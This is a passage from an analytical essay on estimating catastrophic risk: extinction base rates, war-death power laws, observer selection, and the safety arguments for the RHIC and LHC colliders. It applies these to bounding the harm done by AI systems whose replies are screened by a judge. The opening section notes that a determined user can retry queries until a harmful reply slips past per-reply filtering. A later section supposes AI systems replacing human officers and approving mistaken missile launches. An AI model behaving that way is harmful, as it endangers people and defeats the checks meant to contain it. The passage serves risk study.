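For dangerous information, k₁ depends on whether the reader wants to cause harm, whether the reply is correct and tells them something they could not easily find elsewhere, whether they can carry out a harmful plan, and whether anyone stops them. For an agent that controls equipment, k₁ depends more on what the equipment can do and how quickly people can intervene. None of the measurements described here estimates k₁ or k₂.

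Suppose h is 10⁻⁴ and k₁ is 10⁻⁶. Replies that the judge flags then contribute 10⁻¹⁰ to the base rate. With a cap of 100 and a million queries, this contribution alone would give a risk of 1%. But if k₂ is 10⁻⁹, the other replies contribute ten times as much, and the bound on the total risk rises to about 11%. Blocking every flagged reply would remove only about 9% of the base rate. The remaining risk would come from harms that nobody defined or that the judge missed, such as a subtle flaw in code that looks correct.

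Treating each query as an independent chance of harm can also be misleading, because someone who wants dangerous information can keep asking. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, they have a 63% chance of succeeding within 10,000 attempts, which a program could make automatically. Selection with a cap of 100 could reduce the number of attempts needed to about 100. For this kind of harm, the number of determined people may matter more than the number of queries, and limiting repeated attempts may prevent more harm than somewhat lowering the rate per reply.

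Measuring h again after selection would not rule out an increase in k₁. Selection could favour the most usable harmful replies, and so raise k₁ by up to a factor of 100, even if the share of harmful replies stayed at 10⁻⁴.

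## Catastrophes with no recorded case, from human extinction to particle colliders

Researchers can count a chatbot's harmful replies. Human extinction has never happened, so an estimate of ε has to come from the lack of past cases, from smaller disasters or from theory. Physicists faced the same problem when critics warned that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. They could point to a vast number of similar collisions in nature, but no comparable record exists for human decisions.

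### How long people have survived, and which people

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a constant extinction rate of μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this formula to rule out high rates. If the annual risk were one in 14,000, humans would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long. If it were one in 87,000, they would have had a one-in-ten chance, so the true risk is probably lower. Starting the record with the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the one-in-87,000 limit to one in 870,000.

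These limits cover asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural hazards. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say they cannot offer a similar guarantee for nuclear or biological war, which our ancestors did not face. An AI system that imitates people would imitate decisions made with today's technology, whereas nearly everyone in the 200,000-year record lacked the means to wipe out humanity.

A record that starts in 1945, with the first nuclear weapons, covers 81 years. By the rule of three, this shows only that the annual risk is probably below 3.7%. Over 200,000 years, the same rule gives a limit about 2,500 times lower. The shorter record is more relevant but gives a much weaker limit. For a technology only ten years old, the limit is about 26%.

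Another approach is to count inventions instead of years. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* compares several reference classes (sets of past cases to which a new case might belong) to get a starting estimate of the risk from superhuman AI. One class consists of inventions that seemed threatening, none of which caused extinction. Under the paper's prior, after n such inventions, the probability that the next one causes extinction is 0.5/(n + 1). The same history gives 0.61% if each invention counts separately (corresponding to about 80 inventions) and 6.33% if similar inventions count as one category (corresponding to about seven categories).

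Estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2070 range from one in 10,000 to one in six, depending on the reference class. Critics call such disputes "reference-class tennis" because each side can pick the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison someone must accept to reach a high or low figure. For the event bound, the right class is people with the same tools and opportunities as the AI system, but that class has the shortest record.

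### What war deaths imply about extinction

Researchers can try to estimate the chance of a war that kills everyone by extrapolating from past wars, which have killed many people. *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (Hanson, 2007) uses a power law, in which the chance that a war kills more than s people is proportional to s^(−α). According to published data, α is about 0.41. A war ten times as deadly is then only 2.6 times as rare, so most of the expected deaths come from the very largest wars.

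If a war kills at least 1% of the world's population once a century, and the power law held for wars of every size, a war large enough to kill everyone would occur about once in 660 years. But the data include no war that killed most of humanity, so Hanson acknowledges that extending the curve to that range is a guess. He assumes that humanity could recover if about 100 people survived near each other. If people differ little in their ability to survive, a war slightly worse than one that kills most people would kill everyone. A small group is more likely to survive if people differ a lot.

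*Can a conflict cause human extinction?* shows how much an estimate of extinction risk depends on the distribution fitted to the data. It uses estimates of the share of the world's population that died in conflicts each year from 1400 to 2000. The worst year's share was just under 1%, so estimating the risk of extinction means extrapolating by a factor of about 100. The analysis fits 111 types of distribution to the worst tenth of the years. Across these fits, the median annual probability of extinction is zero and the 95th percentile is about 5%. The 5% figure cannot be right, because at that rate humanity would have had less than a one-in-20-trillion chance of surviving those 601 years. A generalized Pareto distribution, the recommended choice in statistical theory for extreme values, gives 0.035%.

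The estimate depends just as much on which years are included. A power law fitted to roughly the deadliest half of the years gives an annual risk of about 0.01%, close to an estimate that Stephen Clare derived from other war data. Fitted to the 32 deadliest years, it gives 9 × 10⁻¹², over ten million times lower. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* favours the lower figure because the most extreme years should be the best guide to extinction.

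This relies heavily on poor data. The highest death rates come from the Thirty Years' War in the 17th century, where an adjustment for missing records multiplies the reported deaths by about 12. Peter Brecke, who compiled the records, called his own figures for the adjustment "not much better than a wild-assed guess". Without the adjustment, the worst years are those of the two world wars. Also, 545 of the 601 years came before nuclear weapons. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, are more cautious. They consider the uncertainty deep because extinction would require events that were either very improbable in the past or entirely new.

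### Whether survivors can learn from survival

People can only observe a past that they survived. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that estimates based on past frequencies therefore understate the risk of catastrophes that would leave no observers. Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, gives a simple model. Let P be the probability that a catastrophe occurred in some past period, and let Q be the chance that humans would survive it. Then

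P(catastrophe occurred, given that humans exist) = PQ/(1 − P + PQ).

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, this probability is 9%, so the true risk is 5.5 times as high as it looks to the survivors. This factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, because survivors then always find a record with no catastrophe in it.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that humanity's survival is itself evidence about the risk. Suppose the annual risk of extinction since 1945 was either 10% or 0.1%. Humanity's chance of lasting 81 years would have been about 0.02% at the higher risk and 92% at the lower, so its survival strongly favours the lower risk. This is so even though anyone alive today would find no past extinction in either case, because at the higher risk there would almost certainly be nobody alive today.

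Thomas argues that how long people have survived is evidence about the extinction rate, because survival time depends on that rate. Thomas compares the opposing view to the example of someone whose fishing net has six-inch holes, who learns nothing about small fish from catching only large ones. The comparison fails because the size of the holes normally has nothing to do with what lives in the pond. For catastrophes that people sometimes survive, past frequencies in worlds with survivors tend to be lower than the true rate, but long survival also makes a high true rate less likely. Thomas finds that these two effects cancel.

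This reply treats a person's own existence as evidence. Someone might reject that if the universe has so many planets that some observers would survive at any extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested the effect of selection by assuming that observers exist. In their simplest model, the ability to do science arises by chance, and selection weakens their limits by at most a factor of about two. If the extinction rate were high, most of the few species that developed science before going extinct would have done so quickly, and would find that their history was short. The record becomes uninformative only if science takes a nearly fixed time to develop, almost as long as humans have existed. They find this implausible because biology and culture involve so much chance.

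Even without correcting for selection, the record since 1945 allows an annual risk of 3.7%, so selection is not the main problem for decisions made since then. But some people use selection itself to estimate the risk. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) defends the doomsday argument, which is that if people alive today are a random sample of everyone who will ever live, humanity probably won't last vastly longer. It concludes that the annual risk of global catastrophe is above 0.2%.

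### If AI took over every human decision

Suppose human decisions carry a 10⁻⁴ annual risk of extinction, close to Clare's estimate for war, and AI systems with an amplification cap of 100 take over all these decisions. Nobody needs to count the decisions, because Nε is the annual risk. The bound is 100 × 10⁻⁴, or 1% a year. Over a century, this would allow up to a 63% chance of extinction, compared with 1% if people kept making the decisions.

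The table shows how much the bound depends on the estimate. Some rows cover only war, while the doomsday figure covers global catastrophes in general.

| Basis | Annual risk | Bound with a cap of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, 32 deadliest years | 9 × 10⁻¹² | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Toby Ord's assumption for nuclear war, as *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* reports it | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.05% |
| Clare's estimate for war | 0.012% | 1.2% |
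| Generalized Pareto fit to war deaths | 0.035% | 3.5% |
| Doomsday argument | Above 0.2% | Above 20% |
| No extinction since 1945 | Up to 3.7% | No limit |

If the base risk were 10⁻⁴ a year and AI took over only the decisions that account for 1% of it, the bound would be about 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year, half from the AI and half from people.

All of these bounds require hazards to add up across decisions, as a trading agent's typing errors do. The hazards in decisions about war often don't. Suppose a missile launch requires two officers to agree, and each independently gives mistaken approval in 1% of false alarms. They would launch by mistake in one in 10,000 false alarms. If two AI systems with caps of 100 replaced them, both could approve every time, making a mistaken launch 10,000 times as likely. Capping how much more often a system does something dangerous does not stop it from giving up a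 safe habit such as refusing.

### Collisions that nature has already tried

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together. As the press began to ask whether it was safe, the laboratory's director asked four physicists for a report, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009). In their review, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, considered three dangers:

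- A collision might create a black hole that swallows the Earth.
- It might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks, which could turn ordinary matter into more of the same.
- It might trigger vacuum decay, in which empty space drops into a more stable state. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have caused collisions like those in particle colliders for billions of years. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) compares the number of these collisions with the number expected at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the equivalent of the LHC's energy have hit the Earth, while the LHC's two largest detectors would each record about 10¹⁷ collisions. Cosmic rays have therefore caused the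 equivalent of the LHC's whole programme of collisions about 100,000 times on Earth, a billion times on the Sun and 10³¹ times in the visible universe.

By the rule of three, 100,000 harmless runs on Earth limit the risk of one more run to about three in 100,000. Including the Sun lowers the limit to about three in a billion, and including the visible universe lowers it to 3 × 10⁻³¹. For vacuum decay at RHIC, Jaffe and colleagues compare the planned 2 × 10¹¹ collisions with about 10⁴⁷ natural ones that could have affected us, which gives a limit of 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

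Natural collisions serve here as the base distribution, so these limits hold only as far as laboratory collisions resemble them.

The biggest known difference is the speed of the products. A cosmic ray hits a nearly stationary target, so whatever it creates keeps moving fast and may pass through the Earth. A collider collides two beams head-on, so its products may move slowly enough for the Earth to capture them. Ellis and colleagues reply that electrically charged black holes would stop inside the Earth even if cosmic rays had created them. Neutral ones might escape, but they would stop inside white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are much denser. If such black holes could grow quickly enough to threaten the Earth, these stars would not have survived as long as they have.

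To bound the risk from strangelets, Jaffe and colleagues used the survival of the Moon, where about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei have occurred at energies that an older accelerator can match. Arnon Dar and two colleagues instead considered collisions between cosmic rays in space, which could leave slow strangelets. Strangelets that drifted into newly forming stars would destroy the stars in explosions resembling supernovae, and astronomers would see more explosions than they do. Dar's group used this to derive an upper limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸ on the probability of catastrophe from ten years of running RHIC.

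The limit from the Moon fails if dangerous strangelets form only in gold-gold collisions at RHIC's energies or above, and only at rest relative to the collision. The limit from stars fails if strangelets decay before reaching a star but last long enough to do damage in a laboratory. Jaffe and colleagues consider these assumptions very unlikely, but rely mainly on theory. A disaster would require strange matter to be stable, small strangelets to last long enough, their charge to be negative, and the collider to be able to make them, and Jaffe and colleagues see good reasons to doubt each condition.

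### How small a risk is small enough

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) objected that physicists called these limits reassuring without asking what level of risk would be acceptable. Depending on the assumptions, the limits from the Moon ranged from 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻¹¹. An early version of the Brookhaven paper said that a limit of about 10⁻⁴ left "a comfortable margin of error", but the physicists withdrew such remarks after Kent criticized them.

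An upper limit on a risk can exceed the true risk, which Kent notes is zero if current theory is correct. But Kent argues that when a limit is the only evidence, people should ask whether they would go ahead if the true risk were that high. With six billion people alive, a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸ means 120 expected deaths, and a risk of 10⁻⁵ means 60,000. Kent thinks the government would not have authorized RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

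Kent then derived a tolerable probability of catastrophe from British policy on nuclear waste, which aims to keep the annual risk to the most exposed people below one in a million. A typical accident would kill perhaps five people. Applying the same limit on expected deaths to a catastrophe that would kill everyone alive gives a tolerable probability of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Counting the 10¹⁷ people who might live over the next billion years lowers it to about 10⁻²².

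Other ways of choosing R give very different answers. Someone might accept a new risk if it is no larger than an unavoidable one, such as the roughly 10⁻⁸ annual chance that a ten-kilometre asteroid hits the Earth. Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime atomic bomb project, reportedly said he would have stopped the first test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million. Kent found no calculation that could support this figure, and the physicist Hans Bethe suggested Compton had made it up.

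Kent acknowledges that an experiment's benefits might justify some risk, which is a different claim from saying that the risk is negligible.

### Evidence from other planets and stars

The Earth's survival raises the same selection problem as humanity's. Tegmark and Bostrom point out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005) that the Earth's survival does not seem to rule out a universe where the typical region suffers vacuum decay every 10,000 years and ours has been extremely lucky. They avoid the problem by looking at objects whose destruction would not have prevented us from existing. The other planets have not turned into black holes or strange matter, and astronomers see many stars that are over ten billion years old.

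This does not work for vacuum decay, because the destruction would reach us at the same time as the light from it. Tegmark and Bostrom instead use the date the Earth formed, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is relatively late. If vacuum decay were common, few regions would last that long, so most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. Tegmark and Bostrom multiply the estimated rate of planet formation at each time t by the chance that a region survives until then, e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average time between catastrophes. Given when the Earth formed, τ is more than 1.1 billion years with 99.9% confidence, which limits the natural risk to about 10⁻⁹ a year. Natural collisions should trigger disasters at least 1,000 times as often as the collider does, so the collider's risk is below 10⁻¹² a year by their estimate.

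Kent objected in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the Earth's formation date is no evidence about most kinds of catastrophe. An asteroid can destroy only a planet that already exists, so a planet that formed late is as likely to survive its next billion years as one that formed early. This is correct, but it does not apply to vacuum decay, the case for which Tegmark and Bostrom most needed the argument, because vacuum decay would also prevent later planets from forming. Kent's more damaging objection is that the factor of 1,000 is only 10 under the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven report, which would raise the limit to 10⁻¹⁰ a year.

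Tegmark and Bostrom also warn that their limits do not generally apply to disasters that people cause, such as nuclear war. The limits do apply to particle colliders, because similar collisions occur naturally.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist at CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should rely on a number like that. A safety argument gives the probability of disaster only if the argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

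P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at 10⁻⁹, its argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the disaster has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The possibility of a flaw then contributes 10⁻⁶, which makes the total risk about 1,000 times the reported one. The total would still be about 10⁻⁶ if the reported risk were 10⁻⁴⁰, so a smaller estimate from the same kind of argument cannot justify an ε below 10⁻⁶. With an amplification cap of 100, the bound on the probability of catastrophe could then be no lower than 100 × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻⁴.

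A one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The strangelet argument from supernovae has about 30 steps. If each has a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, far larger than the calculated risk of disaster. Experts have also made serious mistakes when the stakes were high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because their model ignored reactions involving one form of lithium. Kent had warned in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that even a one-in-a-million chance of error is alarmingly high when the result could be a global catastrophe.

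Errors could also make the true risk lower than the estimate, but a very small probability cannot fall by much. Taleb (2011), in *The Future Has Thicker Tails than the Past*, gives the example of a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1.5, where the chance of a value above 6 is about three in 100,000. If the standard deviation is equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.8, the chance is about seven times as high, even though the average standard deviation is the same.

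This floor does not have to be multiplied by N for a system that makes N decisions, because one flaw in the argument would affect them all. If P(X | not A) is the chance of a catastrophe at any time during the year, the possibility of a flaw adds P(X | not A) × P(not A) to the annual risk, whether the system makes a thousand decisions or a billion.

### What can lower the floor

The best reply is that a flaw in a safety argument does not make the danger real. After RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom showed that its safety argument had neglected observer selection. But their corrected limit of 10⁻¹² a year was lower than the 2 × 10⁻⁹ that Dar's group had calculated. So P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, could be far below one in 1,000, since a disaster would still require several unlikely physical hypotheses to be true.

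Ord and colleagues agree that a good reason to believe this would help, but they want that reason stated. If people tolerated 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of catastrophe given a flawed argument, P(X | not A), would have to be below 0.15%. They consider it overly bold to assume such a low value without a substantive argument.

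Independent arguments are the most practical way to lower the floor, although, like backup versions of a program, they help less if they tend to fail together. The LHC's case for black holes combines three arguments:

1. Black holes should evaporate almost immediately, by a process called Hawking radiation.
2. If they don't evaporate, they should keep an electric charge, so those made by cosmic rays would already have stopped inside the Earth.
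3. If they are both stable and neutral, either they would grow too slowly to matter or they would already have destroyed dense stars.

These arguments are not independent, but the link between the first two strengthens the case. Ellis and colleagues note that a black hole would lose its charge through a process based on principles very similar to those behind Hawking radiation, so if the first argument fails because those principles are wrong, the second is more likely to hold. Links can also weaken the case. Kent points out that the limits from astronomy depend partly on theory, so one theoretical mistake could undermine both the theory and the limits meant to support it.

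Critics worried that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects a pencil to the end of the world, so dropping it and not dropping it seem equally likely to cause a disaster. They also apply their reasoning to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take reported probabilities at face value, they would still raise a reported risk of 10⁻⁹ to about 10⁻⁷.

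### Why the collider base rate is better known

The collider's risk is better known than the risk from human decisions mainly because nearly identical collisions have occurred naturally so many times. The laws of physics also stay the same when technology changes. The Moon, planets and stars provide further evidence, because people could have existed even if the records there showed catastrophes. Nobody chooses collisions by how well they score on a proxy, so such selection can't favour the dangerous ones.

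Human decisions have a record of one planet and 81 years of roughly relevant experience. Showing from survival alone that the annual risk of extinction is below 10⁻⁴ would take about 30,000 years of experience with today's technology, or records from about 370 similar civilizations lasting 81 years each. If AI systems with a cap of 100 took over all the decisions, the human risk would have to be below 10⁻⁶ a year to keep the bound below 10⁻⁴, and confirming that would take about three million years.
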